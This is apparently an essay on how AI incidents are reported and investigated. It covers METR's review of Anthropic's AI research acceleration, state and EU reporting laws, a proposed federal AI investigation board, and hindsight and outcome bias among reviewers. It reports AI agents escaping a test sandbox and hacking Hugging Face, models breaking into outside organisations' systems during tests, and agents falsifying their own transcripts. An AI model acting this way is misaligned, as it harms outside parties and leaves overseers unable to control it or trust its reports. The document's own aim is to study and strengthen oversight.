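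The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the pace could increase further as AI takes over more research. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

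### What Anthropic had said before

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card was about 1.7. METR attributes the difference between 1.7 and its own 1.9 to its use of data from newer, unreleased models. All three figures fit within METR's confidence interval, so the study doesn't show that the cards were wrong. But the threshold is 2, and Anthropic would have seemed further below it to a reader of the first card than to a reader of METR's study.

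Outsiders couldn't have settled this with public data. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the pace. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations shaped their findings.

METR's verdict on Anthropic's August Risk Report is more serious than any difference between system cards. After reading the public and private versions and other internal data, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. In May, METR had criticised the February report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk. It had also warned that Anthropic's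 argument did not account for how much research could speed up before AI automated it fully, which is close to what METR now thinks has happened.

Anthropic's public position then changed within days. In early November, it said in a prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain.

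As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But people who read only the system card could easily conclude that Anthropic hadn't reached the threshold. Anthropic must have known METR's findings by then, since it had gone through the report to redact it, but the timing alone doesn't show that the study changed Anthropic's view.

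### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Both used these rights. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow progress down. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's description of it.

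Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but a company could also use it to withhold almost anything about its progress, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

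McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its policy. The analysis had apparently not come out by mid-November. When it does, readers should check whether it contains evidence that METR had to leave out.

OpenAI gave its investigators narrow access but removed little that affected their conclusions. Anthropic showed METR much more but let it publish much less. Companies may well show outsiders their most sensitive records only if they can block publication of those records, though two cases can't establish a rule. A second group of experts could help by reading the full report in confidence and stating publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions. thezvi would rather Congress obtain the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary.

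## What regulators can require, and how they can investigate

A subpoena would get around a company's redactions, because the company would no longer decide what to hand over, but only someone with the legal power can issue one. After an incident, a public body may have the power to receive a report, to demand documents and testimony, or to investigate and publish its findings. AI laws have mostly granted the first of these powers.

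### Reporting duties

The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. As of December 2026, only the EU's and California's reporting requirements are in force.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Causal analysis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code of practice** | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | Yes, in the code | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
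| **California, SB 53** | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

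California also requires a report within 24 hours when danger is imminent, but that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York deadline, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the Illinois ones. Some Illinois duties start later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that large developers there need not publish safety frameworks until 2028.

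The American reports are short. Under California's statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefings *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* list the same four items for New York and Illinois. OpenAI could have completed such a report without saying who approved the restart of its tests on 7 July.

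A shorter deadline gets the state involved sooner, but the company will know less when it reports. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the attack had been reportable, the company would have had until 4 August to report it under California's rule and until 23 July under New York's. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI left out the warnings that staff had seen in May and June, and it might well have left them out of a report to New York too. The remedy is to require companies to update their reports. In California, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to.

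Europe's code of practice is more demanding. The Act requires developers to track serious incidents and report them with possible corrective measures, and the code explains how a company can comply. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Ezell and colleagues observed that its third draft called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final version kept both requirements. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. However, the root cause analysis it requires concentrates on the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and the safeguards that failed, so a company could complete it thoroughly and still leave out its managers' decisions.

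### Whether a test can be a reportable incident

California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Three of them require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, as the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

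The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition quoted in Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI didn't have to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack. KQED described the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The conclusion may be right, but this description leaves out the law's fourth kind of incident. The exclusion also applies only to tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

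It is less clear whether the agents' behaviour fits the rest of the definition. METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified their transcripts but seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Someone would also have to show that this behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about this for months, and the company makes the first judgement in private.

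Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well. Its models got into real organisations' systems, but nothing published suggests that anyone was hurt or that the models got in by deceiving Anthropic. So a model can break into several companies during tests without its developer having to tell the state. The reporting form's question about internal use suggests that legislators expected some incidents before release, but those incidents still have to meet the same definition.

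EU rules are less clear about testing. The code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, but the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is in real-world conditions. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies because it was testing the model in a closed environment. The Commission could reply that the environment was no longer closed.

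Reporting deadlines also start running only when a company discovers an incident. If Anthropic's January incident had qualified for reporting, California's 15-day period still wouldn't have begun until August. A company that never searches its old transcripts will rarely have anything to report. Legislators could therefore require developers to search past transcripts and disclose how much they searched.

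A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's computer system. This would cover the 2026 incidents without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. It would also cover some trivial cases, but filling in a four-line form for those is a small burden.

### What each regime lets officials do

| Regime | Receive reports | Demand documents | Investigate and publish |
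|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | AI Office | The Commission can request documents and information, with fines for refusal | The Commission can test a model itself, but has no duty to publish an account of what caused an incident |
| **California** | Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general can issue subpoenas under older, general powers | The emergency office publishes an anonymised yearly summary |
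| **New York** | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Through enforcement by the office or the attorney general | No dedicated investigation board |
| **Illinois** | The emergency agency and the attorney general | Through enforcement; the agency and attorney general also receive redacted audit reports | No dedicated investigation board |

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review the reports it receives from developers, and it can pass them to legislators, the governor or federal agencies. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

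The office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine anonymised information from different incidents. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so to keep them anonymous the office will have to leave out nearly everything that another company could learn from. Anonymised summaries work for restaurant hygiene because there are thousands of cases.

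New York's office can also make rules, so it might be able to ask for more detail. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that the office shares enforcement against large developers with the state's attorney general.

Illinois relies more on auditors, requiring large developers to get a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. Keeping the full report could help an investigator years later. But like the outside check that Anthropic has promised, the audit covers compliance, and a company can comply with every rule and still make a bad decision.

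### Public inquiries into the 2026 incidents

No agency had the job of investigating AI incidents, so officials used their existing general powers. *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026) reports that members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 9 September with questions about the Hugging Face break-in. A letter doesn't compel an answer, but a committee can follow it with a subpoena.

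California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into cyber incidents and risks involving the company's models. Bonta said developers have a duty to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. The duty he described is broader than the state's reporting law, so OpenAI can't end the inquiry by showing that it had nothing to report.

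*California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a Reuters story published by CNA, described two more inquiries. Iowa's attorney general was leading a group of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Reuters called this the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Unlike an inquiry into OpenAI alone, an industry-wide inquiry could show whether companies that have disclosed nothing also had incidents.

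These inquiries may obtain the staff messages that OpenAI left out of its own report. But they are poor substitutes for an accident investigation. Bonta wants to know whether the company broke the law, and the FTC is interested in dangers to consumers. Neither has to explain why competent staff let a test continue on 27 June, and a settlement could end a case before anyone does. OpenAI's engineers will presumably answer through lawyers, who will advise them to say as little as possible. No findings from any of these inquiries appear to be public yet.

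Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026) reports that the legislators behind the three state laws responded differently, by calling on companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification. Such an agreement might reduce the number of incidents, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to investigate them.

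### How accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it also needs people who know how the equipment works, so it appoints organisations as parties to an investigation. After a plane crash, these usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union.

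Engineers from the parties help NTSB staff gather the facts, and each party can suggest conclusions. The parties don't take part in the board's analysis or write its report, and their lawyers and insurers can't represent them in the investigation. Critics have long worried that manufacturers can steer an inquiry from inside. The board accepts some of that risk because a part's designer could explain it much faster than an outsider might figure it out.

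The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident but doesn't decide who is liable. It publishes its report and recommendations. Federal law keeps the report out of lawsuits for damages, although the people suing can use much of the factual evidence. The board can't make anyone follow its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days.

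If the NTSB's rules had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face would probably both have been parties. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs, but the company couldn't have chosen the dates of the inquiry or excluded questions about its own response, as it did with METR.

America briefly had something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered in 2021, was a panel of officials and industry experts inside the Department of Homeland Security. It couldn't issue subpoenas, but it concluded in a 2024 report that Chinese hackers' intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

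In January 2025, the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The board existed because of an executive order, so the new administration could remove its members without asking Congress. A board that may embarrass powerful companies and the government needs its own statute and budget, and members whom officials can't easily dismiss.

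### A proposal for an AI investigation board

In the *Guardian* on 8 September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB. They argued that no agency had both the authority and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the article at length.

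The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. Developers would get some protection in return. The body could open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would have to limit it to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies wouldn't face several investigations of the same event.

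**Speed.** A full NTSB investigation often takes a year or more, and an AI company may replace its best model several times in that period. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The board could publish the basic facts within a month, as the NTSB usually does after a serious crash, and issue urgent recommendations before finishing its investigation. It would also need the power to order the company to preserve evidence on the first day. By the time METR's team arrived at OpenAI, the company had deactivated the main model. Arnold and Llerena point out that aircraft operators have to preserve the wreckage, and a similar rule should require AI companies to preserve the model.

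Publishing an investigation's findings could teach other attackers or reveal training methods that are valuable to competitors. The best solution is to give the board everything and let it decide what to withhold from the public. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its redactions to METR's study, but a company shouldn't make the final decision about what to redact.

Few people can interpret thousands of long transcripts, and most of them could earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. It would help to borrow staff from METR, and engineers from the developer under party rules. The board would also need money for computing. METR's team relied on free access to OpenAI's model, but a public investigator shouldn't have to ask for free access.

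Liability is the most difficult objection. Keeping the board's report out of court wouldn't stop an attorney general from demanding the emails the board reviewed, and an engineer who spoke frankly might still end up as a witness. But if Congress protected everything a company gave the board, the company could hand over its most damaging documents to keep them from its victims. A reasonable compromise would protect what people say in interviews with the board, but not records that existed before the investigation. Prosecutors and victims could still use the emails, but would have to conduct their own interviews.

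Giving one agency priority raises a similar problem. It makes sense for the board to see the evidence first, but Bonta shouldn't have to wait a year for the board to finish. Some overlap is unavoidable, because finding the cause of an accident and deciding who should pay for it are different jobs.

The trigger for an investigation would matter more than any of these. If Congress copied the states' definition, the new board might have no authority to investigate an event like the Hugging Face attack, which inspired the proposal. Arnold and Llerena describe that attack as less severe than a plane crash. They also say that agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have hacked outsiders in separate incidents, so a board with a lower threshold would have had several cases to investigate in 2026.

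California and New York can both accept suitable federal reporting rules in place of their own, so under a federal system a developer might send one report to the federal government instead of several to different states.

### When the regulator made the decision

Regulators' own decisions also need reviewing, including decisions to allow a product or not to act on a warning. A decision not to act is easier to forget, because officials may not have to record it.

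In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

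The FAA then asked a panel from NASA and aviation authorities around the world, led by a former chairman of the NTSB, to review how it had certified the flight controls. The panel found that the FAA hadn't understood the automatic system well enough to assess it independently. The review was serious and had a leader from outside the agency, but it covered the original decision to permit the plane. The later decision to leave the plane in service came under public scrutiny mainly because a committee of the House of Representatives obtained the December estimate and released it a year after the FAA produced it.

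The second crash doesn't prove that the decision in December was wrong. The estimate assumed no fix, and officials expected both the instructions and the new software to reduce the risk. Even if the second plane had landed safely, a fair reviewer would ask what evidence officials had that pilots could follow those instructions in an emergency, how long they thought the software would take, and whether they had considered grounding the planes until it was ready.

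An AI regulator could prepare for such a review by keeping its own decision records, especially when it receives a warning and does nothing. Someone from outside the agency should lead the review, since the officials involved may be protecting their careers. Legislators should be able to see the records even if the public can't.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of possible crises. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a dated plan for these crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps between the plans and update the library after drills and real incidents.

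Mengesha mainly wants to help organisations coordinate in an emergency, but the plans would also make later reviews much easier. If an agency had promised to intervene once a model broke into another company's systems, and then did not, it would have to explain why. Mengesha expects organisations to resist, because fixed triggers limit their discretion, and suggests financial bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. A bond might work on a company, but an agency would be paying with taxpayers' money, so a public hearing would probably worry its officials more.

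Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, and according to KQED, he signed California's SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry opposition. Its author, Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong. The emergency office's first yearly summary will provide some evidence of whether he is right. If it contains no incidents from 2026, legislators should conclude that they defined incidents too narrowly.

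## How people come to excuse past choices, and what counters it

Officials with subpoenas can get a company's emails, but they already know how things turned out when they judge the people who wrote them. The managers who made the decision also know the outcome, and they have reputations to protect. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly by giving students short stories or small choices, so nearly all the evidence comes from people with much less at stake than people at an AI company.

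### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his founding 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving Israeli students a description of about 150 words of an obscure event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended, with a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four possible endings.

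English-speaking students who hadn't read an ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who believed an ending had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In other words, the odds roughly doubled, and the effect was strongest for endings that had seemed unlikely. This is a problem for reviewers because serious incidents usually seem unlikely beforehand. If the odds also doubled for releases, a reviewer who would have put the risk at 10% before an incident would put it at about 18% afterwards. If the odds rose 3.5 times, the largest increase in the experiments, the reviewer would put it at 28%.

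The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the story said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In a release review, an alert that staff saw among many others can likewise seem like one that anyone should have noticed. That doesn't excuse every missed warning, since OpenAI's staff did know in June that agents had gone outside their test.

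Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average, which wasn't significantly less than in the first group. A third group tried to guess what people who didn't know the ending had said, and did little better.

People also misremember their own predictions. In another study, which Fischhoff summarises, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Two weeks to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't.

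Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that they also replicated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

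One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), involved 431 people in Brazil. The main comparisons showed no difference, and combining them gave only d = 0.12. The confidence interval in the abstract, 0.07 to 0.37, isn't centred on that estimate, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The other failure has nearly the same title and conclusion, and the two may describe a single project. Many other studies have found hindsight bias, so I think it is real, but a company shouldn't assume that its reviewers inflate every risk by ten points.

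Some of the change is legitimate learning. Fischhoff accepts that someone who sees the same kind of war several times should update their estimates. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that Groß and colleagues (2023) found both hindsight bias and better estimates of things people hadn't judged before. Reviewers may therefore correctly judge a type of release to be riskier than they used to think, while mistakenly believing they always knew it.

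Psychologists have long suspected that hindsight bias makes people overconfident in later decisions, such as a company's decision about its next release. However, Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier evidence that the bias increases confidence in later decisions.

### Outcome bias

A reviewer who remembers the original risk perfectly may still judge the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling people the risk. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead, and the operation succeeded in one version of the case, while the man died in the other.

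Twenty American undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They rated a doctor's decision to operate 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students knew what the doctor knew, so they had no good reason to treat the death as a sign of carelessness.

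The experiment probably understated the effect because every student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave each of 692 online participants only one version of the bypass case (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). The difference between the success and failure versions was large (d = 0.77 to 1.10). Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, d was 0.64, though the confidence interval ran from 0.21 to 1.08.

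Reviewers of releases also usually see only one outcome. If the invented developer's staged release went without incident, they might call the decision to launch with two people on night duty efficient. After a theft, the same staffing would look reckless, even though the head of monitoring's warning was in the record in both cases.

How the rejected option turned out can also affect how people judge a decision. In some of Baron and Hershey's later experiments, people judging decisions about gambles thought the decision-maker's reasoning was better when the rejected gamble turned out badly. A company that delays a model may look wise because a competitor's early release went wrong, even if it had no good reason to delay.

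Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes should count when a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-makers knew. A company that publishes no reasons for a decision therefore has little reason to object when people judge the decision by its result.

Researchers disagree about whether hindsight causes part of outcome bias. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch asked people to look back on the 2012 London Olympics, and their results suggest that hindsight and outcome bias have separate effects. If so, correcting a reviewer's memory of the risk won't be enough, because the outcome can still affect the verdict directly.

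### Liking an option more after choosing it

The people who made a decision have a different problem. Choosing something may make them like it more. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives*, asked people to rate eight products worth about $15 to $30 each, such as a toaster and a desk lamp. In experiments of this kind, people rate several items, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. The usual explanation is that people find doubts about a choice uncomfortable, so they change their opinions to get rid of the doubts.

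Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out a flaw in this method. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice gives more evidence of what someone already preferred. Suppose two managers both give a release plan a 7 and its rival a 6, but only one approves the plan. The one who approves it probably already preferred it by more than one point, so her next ratings will tend to be further apart even if approving it didn't change her mind.

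They demonstrated the flaw by asking students to rank 15 art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh and ninth favourites before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart between rankings. In the second group, they still moved 1.75 places further apart, which the choice can't have caused because the students hadn't made it yet. In a second study, where students knew they would receive the print they picked, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. That difference may reflect a real effect of choosing, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

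Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argued that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof of the flaw was incorrect as stated. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and researchers have since designed studies that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no sign that unpublished null results explained the effect. So choosing seems to change preferences, though some of the earlier evidence was an artifact of the flaw.

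The effect can also last for years. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which 39 undergraduates rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and about three years later. They still preferred the places they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change in this way.

A release manager who approved a close decision might therefore sincerely remember it as an easy one. Delaying the release would seem a worse option than it did at the time, and the manager would give reasons nobody mentioned at the meeting. But Chen and Risen's point also applies, because a manager who defends a release a year later may have been enthusiastic from the start. A reviewer therefore needs an early statement of the manager's confidence before calling the defence rationalisation.

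### Continuing with a failing plan

Someone who chose a plan may also keep putting money into it after it starts to fail, partly because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. The experiments on choice give some reason to expect it, since people who like a plan more because they chose it should be slower to drop it. But people in those experiments ranked art prints, which isn't much like managing a budget.

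Suppose a developer has spent $40 million on a safeguard that keeps failing its tests. Another $10 million would give it a 30% chance of working. A different design would cost $8 million and have a 60% chance. If a working safeguard is worth V million dollars, the expected gain is 0.3V − 10 from continuing and 0.6V − 8 from switching. Switching is better for any positive V. The $40 million appears in neither expression because the developer can't get it back.

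Continuing is sometimes the right choice. If the failing design needed only another $1 million and had a 60% chance of working, the developer should finish it, however badly the first $40 million went. A reviewer should therefore look at the arguments people made for continuing. Evidence that the main fault is now easy to repair is a good reason to go on. "We've already spent a year on this" is a bad sign, and so is changing the pass mark after a failed test.

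OpenAI had already invested in its hacking tests and wanted the results, so its earlier spending could have influenced its decision to restart them on 7 July. But nothing the company has published shows that this happened, and staff may simply have believed they had fixed the problem.

A useful precaution is to have someone who didn't approve the original plan decide whether to continue it. That person has no past choice to defend, but may be too eager to cancel a predecessor's project.

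### Near misses and accepted warnings

A near miss has a good outcome, so outcome bias is likely to make people judge it too kindly. A near miss can be evidence of safety if a safeguard that the company had designed and tested stopped the harm. But if a model got out of its test environment and did no damage only because an outside server was down for maintenance, the company was lucky and has learned that its isolation doesn't work. A reviewer should ask what prevented the harm and whether it will be there next time.

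Several harmless escapes by a model, like a run of releases without incident, are weak evidence of safety. Even if each escape had a 30% chance of causing serious damage, five in a row would all pass without it about 17% of the time. Staff who have seen all five may feel they know from experience that escapes are harmless.

The best-known case of people getting used to a warning is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber rings that should have sealed it. Engineers had found damage to such rings after earlier flights, and NASA and the company that made the boosters discussed it but kept flying. The night before the launch, the company's engineers argued against flying in the cold because cold rubber seals less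 well. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

Safety researchers call the gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. Each time a space shuttle came back with damaged O-rings, the damage could seem a little more normal. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, so a reviewer who looked only for lies or broken rules could miss it.

An AI company could drift in the same way. The invented developer promised to suspend access if testers got past its safeguards twice in a week. Suppose they do, nobody is harmed, and managers raise the limit to three, then to five a month later. Each new limit looks close to the last, so the reviewer should compare five with the original two and ask what evidence, other than the absence of a disaster, justified the increase.

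*Challenger* also shows how hard it is to judge such a history fairly. Readers today know that the rings failed, but engineers in 1985 were also dealing with other possible faults, most of which never killed anybody. The objection on the night before the launch is easier to judge without hindsight, because the engineers named the danger and recommended waiting.

### Opposite errors

After an incident, hindsight and outcome bias make the decision look worse than it was, while the people who made it have reason to see it as better than it was. These errors can partly cancel out, so correcting only one may make the final judgment less accurate.

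In an invented example, a fair reviewer would give a careless release −1 on Baron and Hershey's scale from −3 to 3. Knowing about an incident would lower the score by 0.8, knowing that the release went quietly would raise it by 0.8, and having made the decision oneself would raise it by 1. Real biases may not add up this neatly.

| Who judges the decision | Knows about an incident | Knows it went quietly | Doesn't know the outcome |
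|---|---|---|---|
| **The person who made it** | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| **Someone with no part in it** | −1.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

Only an outsider who doesn't know the outcome would judge the decision correctly. An outsider who knows about the incident would judge it too harshly. The person who made the decision would be too lenient before the outcome is known, calling it neither good nor bad. After the incident, that person's score is nearly right, because their leniency toward their own decision and the harshness from knowing the outcome roughly offset each other.

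The middle column is more worrying because, after a quiet release, the errors all make a careless decision look better. The person who made it thinks it was a good one, and even the outsider barely objects.

Other remedies have similar side effects. Asking why a decision made sense at the time protects staff from being judged in hindsight, but it also invites excuses. Punishing people for bad results may make them careful, but it gives them a stronger motive to defend what they did. Self-justification could be one reason Anthropic's first explanation of its incidents was milder than its last, although the company also had less evidence at first.

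### Testing the countermeasures

The experiments support some remedies more than others:

| Remedy | Who took part | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hiding the outcome** | Students and online volunteers | People who didn't know the outcome, or read a different one, gave different answers |
| **Telling people to ignore the outcome** | Students | Little or no improvement |
| **Warning people about the bias** | Novices and forensic professionals | Mixed |
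| **Having someone else review the decision** | Students | Choosing changed preferences only when people made the choice themselves |
| **Keeping a record made at the time** | People predicting the results of Nixon's trips | Memory was unreliable, so a record would have corrected it |
| **Arguing the opposite case** | No direct test in these experiments | Plausible |
| **Judging the process** | Online volunteers, as judges only | People who rejected judging by outcomes still did it |

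Evidence conflicts on whether warning people about hindsight bias reduces it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect. But *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found that awareness of the bias did help a group of 52 novices who were judging an offender's risk of reoffending. The study's 49 professionals showed no significant hindsight bias even without this help, and they knew more about biases than the novices did.

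Of these experiments on judging the past, only this one included experts, and it was small. If its three conditions were equal in size, each had about 16 professionals, too few to reliably detect anything but a large bias. The professionals also judged cases individually. The engineers and managers who tried premortems on a torpedo plan were experts working in teams, but they were looking for future risks and had no outcome to excuse. So we can only guess how well any of these remedies works on a panel of experts reviewing a past release.

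**Hiding the outcome** from reviewers has the best support as a counter to hindsight and outcome bias, because people can't be influenced by something they don't know. But it is rarely possible for a famous release, and it doesn't address a reviewer's loyalty to colleagues or plans for a similar release.

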